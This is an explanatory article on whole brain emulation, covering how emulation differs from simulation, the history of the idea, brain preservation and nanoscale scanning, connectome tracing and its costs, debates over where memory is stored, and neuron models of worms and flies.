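# Whole Brain Emulation: Building, Copying, Backing Up and Raising Emulated Minds

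## What a brain emulation is

A whole brain emulation is a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to think and act as that brain would. Making one would mean recording and scanning the brain, turning the scan into software, and running the software with a real or simulated body attached. Science fiction writers usually call the procedure mind uploading and its product an upload. Neuroscientists want an emulation for experiments, in which they could stop it, alter it and run it again. Other people hope for backup copies of themselves, and some economists have wondered what would happen to wages if employers could duplicate a good worker.

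No one has emulated a human or mouse brain. Researchers have built whole-brain models of a worm, a larval zebrafish and a fruit fly, and these reproduce a few behaviours, such as the fly's feeding and grooming. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, an October 2025 introduction for newcomers, Schons judged that no brain model was yet fully biologically accurate.

### Emulation and simulation

The word "emulation" comes from computing. An emulator lets a new computer run programs written for an old one by reproducing the old machine's stored bits and the operations on them. It leaves out the currents in the old machine's transistors, because the programs never depended on those in detail. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) applied the term to brains in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They used it for a model that reproduces both what a system does and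 the internal causes of that behavior, at some chosen level of detail, whereas a simulation need only match the behavior.

Their formal version treats a brain as a state that a rule keeps updating. Write x(t) for the complete state at time t, I for the inputs and O for the outputs:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with its own state X and its own rules F and G, simulates the first if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first if F is also the same rule as f under a one-to-one matching of the two systems' states. This extra condition excludes a model whose inner workings are wrong but whose builders have tuned G to hide the errors.

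Requiring an emulation to match the original brain's behavior exactly is too strict. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny differences in the starting state grow until the model behaves differently from the original. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a weaker standard, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. An emulation that meets this standard does something the original person might have done, but it doesn't predict what that person will actually do.

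*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on one person's entire diary. The model would reproduce the writer's style and opinions well. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it would most likely invent a plausible one. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the actual memory, or report that there was none. The model can't do this because the diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain, and a great many different brains could have produced the same pages.

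Recording more of a person's life would not obviously help. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a brain has 100 trillion or more connection strengths, out of 10²² possible connections, and that a recording of a person's whole life would take less than 200 trillion bits. If the wiring followed no pattern, listing which connections exist would take about 28 bits for each, or more than ten times as many bits as the entire recording. Real wiring does follow patterns, so this calculation overstates the gap, but a diary records only a very small part of a life.

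Schons does not use the term "simulation" consistently. In his guide, he calls large language models successful simulations of the brain because they match human output without human machinery. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, he says they are not brain simulators, because their architecture differs from the brain's. The first usage fits the definition better, since a simulation does not have to share the brain's architecture.

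"Digital twin" is an even looser label. On 2 November 2026, Stanford's neuroscience institute announced the Stanford Digital Brain Project to build a digital twin of the human brain. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the team plans to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging, collected from roughly 100 people over five years. One of its main instruments measures blood oxygen and blood flow, which track the activity of neurons only in bulk. By Schons's figures, ordinary imaging of this kind averages tens of thousands of neurons over one to three seconds. A model fitted to such data could predict the measurements very well without containing anyone's synapses, and would be a simulation. IFLScience's *How Close Are Scientists To Creating "Digital Twins" Of Human Brains?* (2026) used the phrase in a stronger sense,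 for a recreation of a single brain that could still learn and adapt, which is much closer to an emulation.

The phrase "at a chosen level of detail" is a weakness in the definition, because anyone can claim an emulation by choosing a coarse enough level. Zanichelli and colleagues respond by setting a minimum standard, part of a larger set of scales for grading models. A model that doesn't meet it for wiring, cell types, plasticity and other features counts as a simulation, even if its builders call it an emulation. They reserve "whole brain" for models with at least 90 per cent of the original's neurons. They treat faithfulness separately, since a model can have every required part and still predict the brain badly. Schons has a shorter list of required parts and finds no existing model that has them all. Strictly speaking, then, emulation is still a goal, though people in the field apply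 the word freely to the models they have.

### The parts of a brain

A neuron is a nerve cell. It takes in signals from other cells and, when they excite it enough, sends out a brief electrical pulse called a spike. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, a fruit fly's brain about 140,000, a mouse's about 70 million and a human's about 86 billion.

Neurons meet at synapses, junctions where one cell passes a signal to the next, usually by releasing a chemical across a gap of 20 to 30 nanometres. Synapses differ in strength, so the same spike can have a large effect on one neighbour and hardly any on another. A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses that join them. It shows which neurons are connected, but gives only limited evidence of how strong each synapse is or how each cell behaves.

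A brain learns and remembers through changes in its synapses and neurons, called plasticity. Some synapses strengthen or weaken within minutes, some of the small spines that carry them appear or vanish over hours or days, and the branches of a neuron can grow and retract over months. A model that leaves out all these changes, called a frozen model, can react to events but cannot form lasting memories of them.

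Neuromodulation is a slower, broader kind of signalling, in which chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin change how neurons respond to their other inputs. Two brains with identical wiring could therefore behave quite differently if their chemistry differed. Sandberg and Bostrom counted more than 200 known neuromodulators in 2008 and expected the list to grow. They thought a working emulation would probably need to include all of their interactions, because neuromodulators affect mood, learning, perception and consciousness.

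### Recording, mapping and modelling

Building an emulation involves three tasks. Researchers record activity in the living brain, using electrodes or fluorescent molecules that light up when a neuron fires. After death, they map the brain's structure by fixing the tissue chemically, cutting it into slices tens of nanometres thick, imaging each slice and tracing every neuron from one slice to the next. Mapping destroys the brain, so any recordings from the same animal must be made first. Researchers then write a model made up of equations for each neuron and synapse, connected according to the map. They use some of the recordings to help set values in the equations that the map doesn't determine, and hold back others to test whether the finished model predicts what the brain did.

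The 2008 roadmap divided the work differently, into scanning the brain, interpreting the scan and running the result. It left open how much of a neuron's behaviour one could deduce from an image of it. By 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues had made recording living activity a separate task, and they still listed inferring function from structure as unsolved. This matters most for large brains, because nobody can record every neuron of a living mammal at once, whereas dead tissue can be imaged over years.

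None of the three jobs requires understanding how a brain produces thought. Sandberg and Bostrom hold that a database of the parts, together with the local rules for how each part changes from moment to moment, would be enough in principle. They add that in practice, without some theory of what the parts do, nobody would know which data to collect or how to tell whether the model was working.

### A stored state and a running one

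The equation above separates the state x from the repeated application of the rule f, a distinction that the phrase "a mind in a computer" blurs. A snapshot is a file that records the value of every variable in an emulation at one moment. While it sits on a disk, the file doesn't change, has no thoughts and forms no memories. To run the emulation, a computer loads the snapshot, applies the rule, replaces the old state with the new one, and repeats the update for as long as it has power. If there is an emulated mind, it belongs to that process. Its subjective time, the time it experiences, depends on how many updates the computer has made. If the computer paused for a century between two updates, the emulation could learn of the gap only from the outside world.

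An emulation can therefore be copied and backed up. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, supposed that uploads would have extra wiring through which their current state could be "read out" and "written in" cheaply. If the resulting file is kept unused, it is a backup that can be loaded if the running emulation is lost. If it is loaded into a second machine while the first keeps running, there are two emulations, identical at that moment and diverging as their experiences differ. Random noise in the model could make them diverge even in identical surroundings, unless both machines used the same random numbers.

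A snapshot of a running emulation is more complete than a scan of a living brain, because every variable in the model is already stored in a computer's memory. The proposed scanning methods capture the brain's structure but lose its activity at the time of the scan, including patterns of firing, calcium levels inside cells and the diffusion of chemicals. Sandberg and Bostrom expect that this would probably cause amnesia for the period just before the scan. They think it very unlikely that more than this depends on the lost activity, and cite people who were still themselves after waking from comas, or after being revived when near-drowning in cold water had temporarily stopped their brain activity. Those cases are good evidence that a person can survive an interruption in brain activity, but weaker evidence about scanning, because the revived patients kept their own brain chemistry and a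 scan may miss some of it.

### The assumption about causes and minds

Anyone who expects a brain emulation to have a mind must assume that the right causal organisation is enough to produce one. On this assumption, a system has a mind if its parts affect one another as the parts of a brain do, whatever they are made of. Philosophers call the underlying idea multiple realizability, the claim that different physical systems can have the same mental state.

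Sandberg and Bostrom arrange the possible successes of whole brain emulation in a rough order, and this claim is necessary only near the top. A model that behaves enough like a particular person to do that person's job requires no strong metaphysical assumption, but it does require scientific ones. Brain activity must be something a computer can calculate, at least in every respect that affects behaviour. There must also be some level of detail below which individual events don't matter, just as single electrons don't matter to the logic of a computer chip. Turbulent fluids have no such level, and if brains have none either, whole brain emulation is infeasible.

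People who otherwise take emulation seriously disagree about the larger assumption. The survey *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025) asked people who work on preserving the dead for possible revival whether an emulation could count as reviving someone. It notes that fidelity clearly matters and that the hardware might too, with some people expecting to need computers built on the pattern of nerve tissue. One respondent remarked that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about surviving in this way would, by definition, go on expressing enthusiasm. By the same reasoning, a sceptic's emulation would go on expressing doubt. An emulation's testimony is therefore poor evidence, which counts against the hope in the 2008 roadmap that apparent success would itself be persuasive support for multiple realizability. Hanson had pointed out earlier that an upload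 must act as if it feels, because the original did, and that many people will therefore believe that it does. Whether they would be right is a question about consciousness, which the roadmap and the 2025 report both set aside.

### History of the idea

In 1929, the physicist J. D. Bernal imagined that people might replace their brain cells one by one with synthetic parts without losing continuity of consciousness. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel *The City and the Stars* (1956), a computer stores the minds of a city's inhabitants and repeatedly gives them new bodies. The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the first popular account with technical detail in *Mind Children* (1988). In his best-known scenario, which *Pattern Identity* retells, a robot surgeon opens the patient's skull and rests a hand covered in microscopic instruments on the brain. The instruments scan the first few millimetres of tissue,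 and software then takes over the brain's work piece by piece while the patient remains conscious.

A year later Ralph Merkle wrote the first careful technical analysis. He predicted that a complete map of the connections in a human brain was only a few decades away. Nearly four decades later, the largest piece of human brain that Zanichelli and colleagues listed at that resolution was a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole.

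In his 1994 essay, the economist Hanson shifted the question from whether uploading would work to what its effects would be. He compared uploading to porting a program to a new machine, which a programmer can do by knowing the language it is written in, without understanding the program itself. Most of the essay covers the consequences of cheap copying, including falling wages and a population that grows as fast as factories can build hardware. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap, which came out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford, gave the field its definitions and a list of assumptions to test. The 2025 report measures progress against the roadmap and estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

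In most of this literature the emulated mind starts as an adult. Hanson emphasised that copies need no upbringing or training before they go to work. Alternatively, one could start many separate minds from a single stored mind or generic brain model (a "template mind"), or bring an artificial mind from an immature state to an adult one in steps, with checks between them ("staged maturation"). Both terms are descriptive phrases with little literature of their own. The roadmap comes closest to these ideas where it distinguishes a species-generic emulation, which shows the full range of human behaviour and can learn as humans do, from an individual emulation, which also keeps most of the memories and skills of the particular brain it was made from.

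## Preserving and scanning a brain

The finest parts of a brain's wiring determine how detailed a scan has to be. A synapse is 200 to 800 nanometres wide, and the thinnest axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's spikes to other cells, are about 50 nanometres wide. To follow them reliably, researchers want voxels (three-dimensional pixels) 10 to 20 nanometres on a side, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. A scan of a human brain at 10 nanometres would contain about 1.2 × 10²¹ voxels.

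### Fixing the tissue

Technicians start by pumping an aldehyde such as formaldehyde through the brain's blood vessels. It forms chemical bridges between neighbouring proteins, which hold the cells in position and stop all activity. Current technology can't undo those bridges selectively, so the brain can't be revived after this step, even though it hasn't been cut yet.

For storage over decades, the company 21st Century Medicine developed aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation, which adds antifreeze after the fixative and then cools the brain to a very low temperature. The non-profit Brain Preservation Foundation awarded the company prizes in 2016 for preserving a rabbit brain and in 2018 for a pig brain. To win, the company had to show that people could trace nerve fibres without a break through sample blocks from all over the brain, and argue convincingly that the structure would last a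 century. Freezing without aldehydes has not met this standard, partly because the antifreeze draws water out of the brain and shrinks it until synapses are hard to identify. No one has yet shown preservation of this quality across a whole human brain.

Delay is a large part of the difficulty with preserving human brains. Laboratory staff can begin fixing an animal's brain as it dies, but the law makes them wait until a person is legally dead, and by then the tissue has begun to decay. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* collected estimates from 22 of the 46 practitioners invited. For a body cooled within minutes of cardiac arrest, most thought the chance that 95 per cent of synapses could no longer be traced back to their cells would reach 50 per cent somewhere between a few hours and a few days. The blood vessels may fail sooner, leaving regions that the fixative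 can't reach. Soaking the whole brain in fixative avoids the vessels, but the chemical seeps inward slowly and the deep regions may decay first. Only six of the 22 thought soaking was likely to preserve the wiring of an entire human brain, even if it started right after death. They were less worried about storage, and 16 thought a well-fixed brain would probably still be traceable after 50 years in a refrigerator.

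### Why no one can scan a living brain this way

Every known way of imaging a living brain is too shallow, too coarse or too harmful. Tissue scatters light, so the best microscopes for living mice reach only about 1.3 millimetres deep, with a resolution of 0.5 to 1 micrometre, while a human brain is 93 millimetres high. Electron beams can image only slices or surfaces of dead tissue. X-rays pass through a whole brain, but a dose high enough to show synapses would damage it. Magnetic resonance imaging is harmless and reaches everywhere, but it is far too coarse.

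Another obstacle is that a slow scan of a living brain would combine parts recorded at different times into a state the brain was never in. Even optimistic plans for scanning a human brain allow about a year for imaging, and some synapses change strength within minutes.

Chemically fixed brain tissue stays still, but most imaging methods destroy it by slicing it, shaving it away or dissolving the bonds that hold it together. X-ray imaging can leave a sample whole, but chemicals must first kill and stain the tissue. Whether the person also dies depends on one's view of personal identity.

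### Three ways to image fixed tissue

Electron microscopy has produced nearly every synapse-level map so far. Technicians stain the tissue with osmium or another heavy metal to make cell membranes stand out. Some laboratories then cut sections 30 to 100 nanometres thick and image them one at a time. Others image the surface of a solid block, shave off a layer with a diamond knife or an ion beam, and image the new surface. They can't re-image a layer once it has been removed. An ion beam can remove layers as thin as 5 nanometres, which gives finer depth resolution. The fastest machines split the electron beam into 91 and reach 3.6 billion voxels a second in bursts. Over months of operation, with sample changes and downtime, the rate falls to 100 to 200 million voxels a second.

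Electron microscope images are grey and show the shape and size of a synapse, but they give little information about its receptors and transmitters. These affect how strongly the synapse acts and whether it excites or inhibits the next cell.

Expansion microscopy enlarges tissue so that an ordinary light microscope can show details it would otherwise blur together, which are those closer than about 250 nanometres. Technicians embed a fixed section in a gel similar to the absorbent material in nappies, loosen the tissue's proteins chemically and add water. As the gel swells, it pulls the tissue apart evenly. Routine protocols stretch it 4 to 16 times in every direction. At 16 times, the volume grows 4,096-fold, and a human brain would fill about five cubic metres.

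In 2025, Tavakoli and colleagues used a form of expansion microscopy called LICONN to reconstruct neurons in small samples of mouse cortex and hippocampus, about as accurately as the best electron microscopy. By labelling chosen proteins in the same samples, they could also distinguish excitatory from inhibitory synapses and find gap junctions, direct electrical links between cells, which are hard to find with an electron microscope. However, researchers must decide in advance which proteins to label, and extra rounds of staining mean imaging the tissue again.

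X-ray microscopes can image blocks several millimetres across, which would avoid most of the slicing. Bosch and colleagues resolved individual synapses this way in 2023, but the best instruments depend on synchrotrons, large particle accelerators with long queues for beam time. The international SYNAPSE consortium plans to X-ray an entire human brain and has reached one cubic millimetre a minute, fast enough to finish in a little over two years. However, it scans at 300 nanometres, which is too coarse to show how neurons connect. Scanning at 10 nanometres would produce 27,000 times as many voxels.

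Expanding the tissue before X-raying it might close that gap. *A First Step for Expansion X-Ray Microscopy* (2026) describes a gold stain that makes cell bodies visible in expanded tissue. But the stain also sticks to too much other material, so it doesn't yet show the fibres between the cells.

The table uses figures that Zanichelli and colleagues collected.

| | Electron microscopy | Expansion microscopy (LICONN) | X-ray imaging |
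|---|---|---|---|
| Detail | voxels of about 10 nm | about 20 nm across, 50 nm in depth | about 30 nm in small blocks; 300 nm for the whole-brain project |
| Speed | 100–200 million voxels a second | 17 million voxels a second | 1 mm³ a minute at 300 nm |
| Equipment | $0.5–10 million per microscope, and about as much again in upkeep over 3–5 years | standard, fairly cheap light microscope | beam time at a synchrotron |
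| Molecular information | very little | chosen proteins, labelled in colour | little so far |

### Tracing and proofreading

Software aligns the images and then works out which voxels belong to the same cell. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes flood-filling networks, a family of programs that start from a single pixel and spread to all the others in the same object. The programs make two kinds of mistake. A split breaks one neuron into pieces, so a model built from the map loses some of the neuron's connections. A merge joins two neurons and gives the model connections that the brain never had.

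Even a low error rate in tracing is a serious problem because axons are long. An axon one millimetre long crosses 50,000 images spaced 20 nanometres apart. If tracing failed at random once in 50,000 images on average, nearly two-thirds of such axons would contain at least one error. Missing or misaligned sections cause many of the failures, so damage during cutting leads to errors in the reconstructed wiring.

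People therefore proofread the results. By Schons's figures, proofreading takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit fly neuron and can take 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron. In 2023, the Wellcome Trust estimated that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and proofreading it $7–21 billion.

Google's PATHFINDER software could substantially reduce the cost of proofreading. It proposes ways to join fragments and rejects those that don't look like real neurons. Its developers reported an 84-fold gain in proofreading speed on high-quality images. Schons expects proofreading to be largely automatic within a few years. Zanichelli and colleagues are more cautious because the result still has to be confirmed on other datasets and kinds of microscope. Januszewski and Jain, who work on the software, wrote in September 2026 that mapping even a fly's brain still takes years of human checking.

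Protein barcoding makes neurons easier to tell apart. Viruses carry genes for marker proteins into living neurons, and each cell makes a random combination of the proteins. If a section is lost, software can match the pieces of an axon on either side of the gap by their barcodes. Twenty-five markers, each present or absent, give about 34 million combinations. About 2,400 human neurons would share each combination, but Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that only about 10 million of the brain's neurons would share one with a cell they connect to. Many of those could still be told apart by position.

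Delivery is the harder problem. A leading virus injected into the bloodstream reaches 5 to 20 per cent of brain cells, and the markers spread unevenly inside a neuron, so the far end of an axon may not match its cell body. Barcoding also can't help with brains already in storage, because the neurons have to be alive to make the proteins. E11 Bio, a non-profit, is trying to make the method work for whole mouse brains.

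### What researchers have mapped

John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues published the first connectome in 1986, after tracing the neurons of the worm *C. elegans* by hand in images of several animals. Complete connectomes still exist only for small animals.

| Animal | Part imaged | Neurons | Proofreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | whole nervous system, in about ten animals | about 300 each | complete |
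| Fruit fly, adult female | brain | 139,255 | complete (2024) |
| Fruit fly, adult male | brain and nerve cord | more than 166,000 | complete (2026) |
| Zebrafish larva | whole brain | more than 70,000 | in progress |
| Mouse | 1 mm³ of visual cortex | about 120,000 | about 1,700 neurons |
| Human | 1 mm³ of temporal cortex | about 16,000 | 104 neurons at release |

The map of the female fly's brain came from FlyWire, a project in which scientists and trained proofreaders correct automated tracings online. The male map, published on 3 September 2026, is the largest complete one by number of neurons and includes 125 million connections. According to Janelia Research Campus' *Male CNS Connectome*, it comes from a single fly. It includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so researchers can follow signals from the eyes and antennae to the neurons that drive the muscles. The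 map also allowed the first synapse-by-synapse comparison of the sexes, described in MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026). Where the male and female brains are alike, Januszewski and Jain expect the comparison to show how much individuals vary. An emulation of one particular animal would need to capture such individual differences.

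The zebrafish work is less complete but more useful in one way, because it combines activity and wiring from the same animal. Researchers from Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded about 70,000 neurons in a living larva and then imaged its brain, and Google has released a preliminary version of the combined dataset. The largest samples scanned from mammalian brains are still only a cubic millimetre. The data from the human sample, which surgeons removed from a patient during epilepsy surgery, took up 1.4 petabytes. A US National Institutes of Health programme aims to scan about one-thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028.

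### How long a human scan would take, and what it would cost

A rough estimate for electron microscopy starts with the mouse. A mouse brain of 500 mm³ contains 5 × 10¹⁷ voxels at 10 nanometres. One 91-beam microscope working day and night at 200 million voxels a second would need 2.5 × 10⁹ seconds, or about 80 years, so twenty of them would need four. A human brain of 1,200 cm³ is 2,400 times larger:

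80 × 2,400 ≈ 190,000 microscope-years

To finish in ten years, a laboratory would need 19,000 microscopes. Buying them at $0.5–10 million each would cost between about $10 billion and $190 billion. At the lower of the two working speeds, 100 million voxels a second, the laboratory would need twice as many microscopes.

The same calculation for expansion microscopy is rougher still. Tavakoli and colleagues used LICONN to image 0.001 mm³ in 6.5 hours, or about 1.35 mm³ a year. At that rate, a mouse brain would take 370 microscope-years and a human brain about 890,000. This extrapolates from one small experiment by a factor of more than a billion, and it leaves out tissue preparation and extra rounds of staining. But the team used a standard microscope not built for speed. With optics as fast as the best electron microscopes, the human figure would drop to about 75,000 microscope-years, on much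 cheaper machines.

Storage looks manageable by comparison. A human brain scan at 10 nanometres would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, an appreciable share of the world's roughly 16 zettabytes of storage in 2025. Existing compression can shrink such images up to 128-fold without harming the tracing, which would bring the total to around 20 exabytes.

In 2025 dollars, the first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron, and recent work on larval zebrafish cost about $100 per neuron. Mammals cost more. Schons estimates that proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per neuron for rodents. At $100 per neuron, a human connectome would cost $8.6 trillion. To map a whole brain for about $1 billion, the full cost would have to fall to $10 per neuron for a mouse and one cent per neuron for a human.

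Schons thinks that automatic proofreading would lower the cost of a first mouse connectome to the low hundreds of millions of dollars and a first human connectome to about $100 billion. He also guesses that the first complete human emulation will cost tens of billions, which is less than his estimate for the connectome alone. He warns that his estimates could easily be off by a factor of ten.

### Whether structure holds memory and personality

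Even a perfect wiring map would not fully capture a particular person if some of that person's memories were stored outside the wiring. The usual view is that memories are stored in the connections between neurons and the strengths of those connections. Other candidates include chemical changes to a cell's DNA, the ion channels that set how readily a neuron fires, the insulation around axons and the mesh of proteins around cells. Electron microscope images would not show several of these.

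Sandberg and Bostrom cite comas and near-drownings, and *Structural brain preservation* describes a planned equivalent in which surgeons cool a patient until the brain's electrical activity stops. Long-term memory and personality survive these operations without major harm. In another study, worms kept a learned behaviour after being frozen and revived, but *Extending biostasis to pregnancy* acknowledges that one of its authors ran that study and that nobody has independently repeated it. Neither result shows whether the wiring or the molecules held the memories, because both stayed in place.

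In *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) cite a finding that when mature hippocampal neurons are cooled, the tiny spines that carry synapses disappear, then return in the same places on rewarming. Something other than the spines must therefore store their locations.

The same researchers surveyed 312 neuroscientists, of whom 33 had published on the physical basis of memory and 279 came from the abstract lists of a computational neuroscience conference. The questionnaire was finished by 230 of them. Among those who answered, 70.5 per cent agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of changes in connectivity and synaptic strength. Only 45.6 per cent agreed that anyone could, even in principle, read a specific memory from a complete static map of a brain, including its molecules, and 32.1 per cent disagreed. The two results are compatible, since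 a brain could store a memory in its structure in a form that no one could interpret without observing the brain's activity. Respondents most often chose recordings of changing activity when asked what else might be needed to read a memory.

The respondents also gave probabilities, assuming perfect preservation. The median was 41 per cent that someone could decode at least some long-term memories from a preserved brain. It was 40 per cent that someone could build an emulation with the original animal's memories using only the brain's structure and general data about the species, and 62 per cent if researchers had first recorded that animal's own brain cells. The first two figures are oddly close, because an emulation would need far more information than decoding a few memories. Answers to the first question clustered around 10 and 75 per cent. Memory specialists gave a median of 30 per cent,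 against 50 for the conference group, but there were so few specialists that the difference could be chance. Fewer than one in eight of those invited replied, and the questions covered memory but not personality.

A majority of the survey's respondents thought that reading a memory would, in at least some cases, require knowing the types and locations of individual biomolecules. If they are right, the electron microscope maps made so far lack information needed to emulate an individual, and better tracing won't supply it.

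A larger share of the biostasis practitioners, 17 of the 21 who chose a standard answer, agreed that memories lie mainly in connections and their strengths. They gave a mean probability of 62 per cent that emulation will ever be technically able to revive anyone preserved by 2025. This mean isn't directly comparable with the neuroscientists' medians, and people who work in the field have reason to be hopeful. Even so, they gave a mean probability of 38 per cent that today's methods, carried out perfectly, would lose the information needed to bring a person back. Four of them said that no physical measurement could convince them that a brain had kept its memories. Another wanted experiments showing that when a mammal's connections survive preservation, its memories do too.

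## Turning a scan into a running model and testing it

To make a connectome run, modellers must add rules for how each neuron responds to its inputs, how strongly each synapse acts and how both change with experience. Neuroscientists have good equations for a neuron's response over milliseconds. They know much less about the strengths of synapses, and very little about how neurons and synapses change over hours and days.

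### Choosing a neuron model

The simplest model in wide use is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which treats a whole cell as a single point with one voltage. Inputs push the voltage up or down, and between inputs it leaks back towards a resting value. When it reaches a threshold, the model registers a spike, resets the voltage and passes the spike on. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, used this form for the brain of a fruit fly:

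dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

Here v is the neuron's voltage, V_rest is its resting value of −52 millivolts, and g is the input it receives through its synapses. T, 20 milliseconds, sets how fast the voltage leaks, and τ, 5 milliseconds, sets how fast the input fades. When a neuron that connects to this one fires, g changes 1.8 milliseconds later, rising if that neuron is excitatory and falling if it is inhibitory, by 0.275 millivolts for every synapse between the two. The neuron fires when v reaches −45 millivolts. Solving the equations for a neuron at rest shows that v rises at its peak by about 16 per cent of the jump in g, so roughly 160 excitatory synapses must act at once to make the neuron fire.

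Hodgkin-Huxley models, named after the two physiologists who worked out the equations in 1952, calculate the spike from the behaviour of ion channels instead of adding one when the voltage reaches a threshold. Ion channels are proteins in the cell's membrane that let sodium, potassium and other charged atoms through. The voltage opens and closes the channels, and the current through them changes the voltage. A multi-compartment version divides the cell into segments, each with its own voltage and channels, and lets current flow between neighbouring segments. Unlike a point neuron, it can therefore represent inputs that interact on one branch before they reach the cell body.

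The added detail takes more computing. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse neuron takes 0.3 million arithmetic operations a second if it is modeled as a point, and 4 million if it is modeled with five compartments. The detail also requires more data, because someone must measure or guess the number and timing of each type of channel in each type of cell. A detailed model with wrong values may predict worse than a crude one. Nobody yet knows how much detail a faithful emulation needs, and the answer may differ between animals. For example, many worm neurons send graded signals and never spike, so the integrate-and-fire model suits them badly.

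### Values the wiring leaves open

The number of synapses between two cells is only a rough guide to how strongly one affects the other, and recordings of activity can leave this strength uncertain. If neurons A and B both excite C and always fire together, an experimenter can't tell from recordings which one affects C more, and has to silence one of them to find out. A whole brain has a great many such ambiguities.

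Randi and colleagues activated neurons in the worm's head with light and measured how the signal travelled between 23,433 pairs of cells. The signal often took routes that researchers couldn't have predicted from the worm's connectome, which had been available for nearly four decades. This happened because neurons also release chemicals that act at a distance.

Fly modellers have dealt with the missing values in different ways. Shiu and colleagues gave every synapse the same strength and adjusted that one number until the model's feeding circuit responded to sugar about as expected. Lappalainen and colleagues, modelling the fly's visual system, left 734 values free and set them by training the network to detect motion in film clips. They then checked the network against known properties of real visual neurons. This training method works only where researchers know what task a circuit performs.

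Cowley and colleagues filmed 459 pairs of courting flies, silencing one of 23 types of visual neuron in each group of males. When they trained an artificial network on a group's behaviour, they switched off the unit that matched the silenced neurons. They used no recordings of neural activity in training, but the units' responses had a correlation of 35 per cent with those of the real neurons. The network wasn't built from a connectome, so it is a simulation in which some units are matched to types of neuron.

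A complete set of interventions would have to cover about 20 billion ordered pairs of neurons in a fly's brain. Pospisil and colleagues point out that only about 0.01 per cent of these pairs share a synapse, so only around two million would need testing if unconnected neurons have little direct effect on each other. The worm experiments give reason to doubt that assumption.

For mammals, Zanichelli and colleagues recommend starting with small animals, in which researchers can measure nearly everything, to learn how structure and molecules determine function. Researchers would then use that relationship to fill in the values for a scanned mouse or human brain. The plan depends on the relationship holding across species, which no one has tested at that scale.

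### Plasticity and frozen models

In most connectome-based models that researchers have built, the neurons fire and affect one another, but the connections are frozen as they were in the scan. Such a model can hold information only while activity keeps circulating, perhaps for some seconds. A frozen human emulation might understand a question and answer it, but it wouldn't remember the conversation the next day. It couldn't learn a name or get used to an unfamiliar virtual body. It also couldn't pick up new physical skills, which even people with severe amnesia can usually do.

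Changes that last for hours or longer are the hardest to model. They depend on which genes a cell switches on and which proteins it makes, so a model has to account for sleep, hormones and stress as well as spikes.

Modellers have some learning rules, such as spike-timing-dependent plasticity, in which a synapse strengthens if the sending cell fires just before the receiving cell and weakens if it fires just after. Rules like this reproduce what happens when experimenters stimulate cells in set patterns. Nobody knows whether they also hold during normal brain activity, and this is very hard to measure because one would have to follow the same synapse for days in a living brain. The imaging methods that show a synapse in full detail destroy it, so each experiment captures only one moment in its history.

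To collect the data in a dish, a laboratory grows a neuron, stimulates it, fixes it and reads out its molecules. An estimate posted online in 2026 puts the cost at $30–100 per measurement, or about $100 million for a million measurements and $5–10 billion for a hundred million. Nobody knows whether the number needed is closer to a million or a hundred million. The neurons also take one to three months to mature, which slows every round of experiments.

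An error in a learning rule is worse than an error in a spiking rule because it accumulates. Each wrong change to a synapse alters later activity, which drives further changes. Learning can also fail while conversation still seems normal, as when sedatives such as benzodiazepines stop a person forming memories but leave them able to talk. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might pass an hour-long interview but months later have a different temperament or have stopped working.

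### Worm, fly and larger models

OpenWorm, a volunteer project launched in 2011, combined the worm's connectome with a physical model of its body. Few of the worm's ion channels had been recorded, so the team borrowed values from other species. The version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe can crawl, but its neurons get no sensory feedback from its body.

BAAIWorm, published by Zhao and colleagues in 2024, closes that loop. It has 136 of the worm's roughly 300 neurons, each a multi-compartment model with up to 14 types of ion channel, and a body with 96 muscles. The team checked five neurons against electrical recordings and gave the others parameter values from cells with similar functions. They then adjusted the synapses until the neurons' activity rose and fell together much as it does in living worms. This match is weak evidence that the model has the right causes, because the team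 fitted the synapses to produce it. The model doesn't learn, but it zigzags towards a chemical attractant, and it moves forward less well when the team removes its synapses.

Simeon and colleagues ignored the worm's biology and trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. The networks predicted about the next 20 seconds of activity. The team's results imply that predicting about two minutes would require recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

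Shiu and colleagues built the most fully tested model of a whole brain. It has about 127,400 neurons and 50 million synapses, and software predicted from the microscope images whether each neuron excites or inhibits others. No neuron fires until the modeller activates some of them. The team mostly watched MN9, a motor neuron that lifts part of the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. When the sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, MN9 responded in every run. After the team randomly shuffled the connection weights, MN9 responded in only one run out of 100, so the result depends on the fly's actual wiring.

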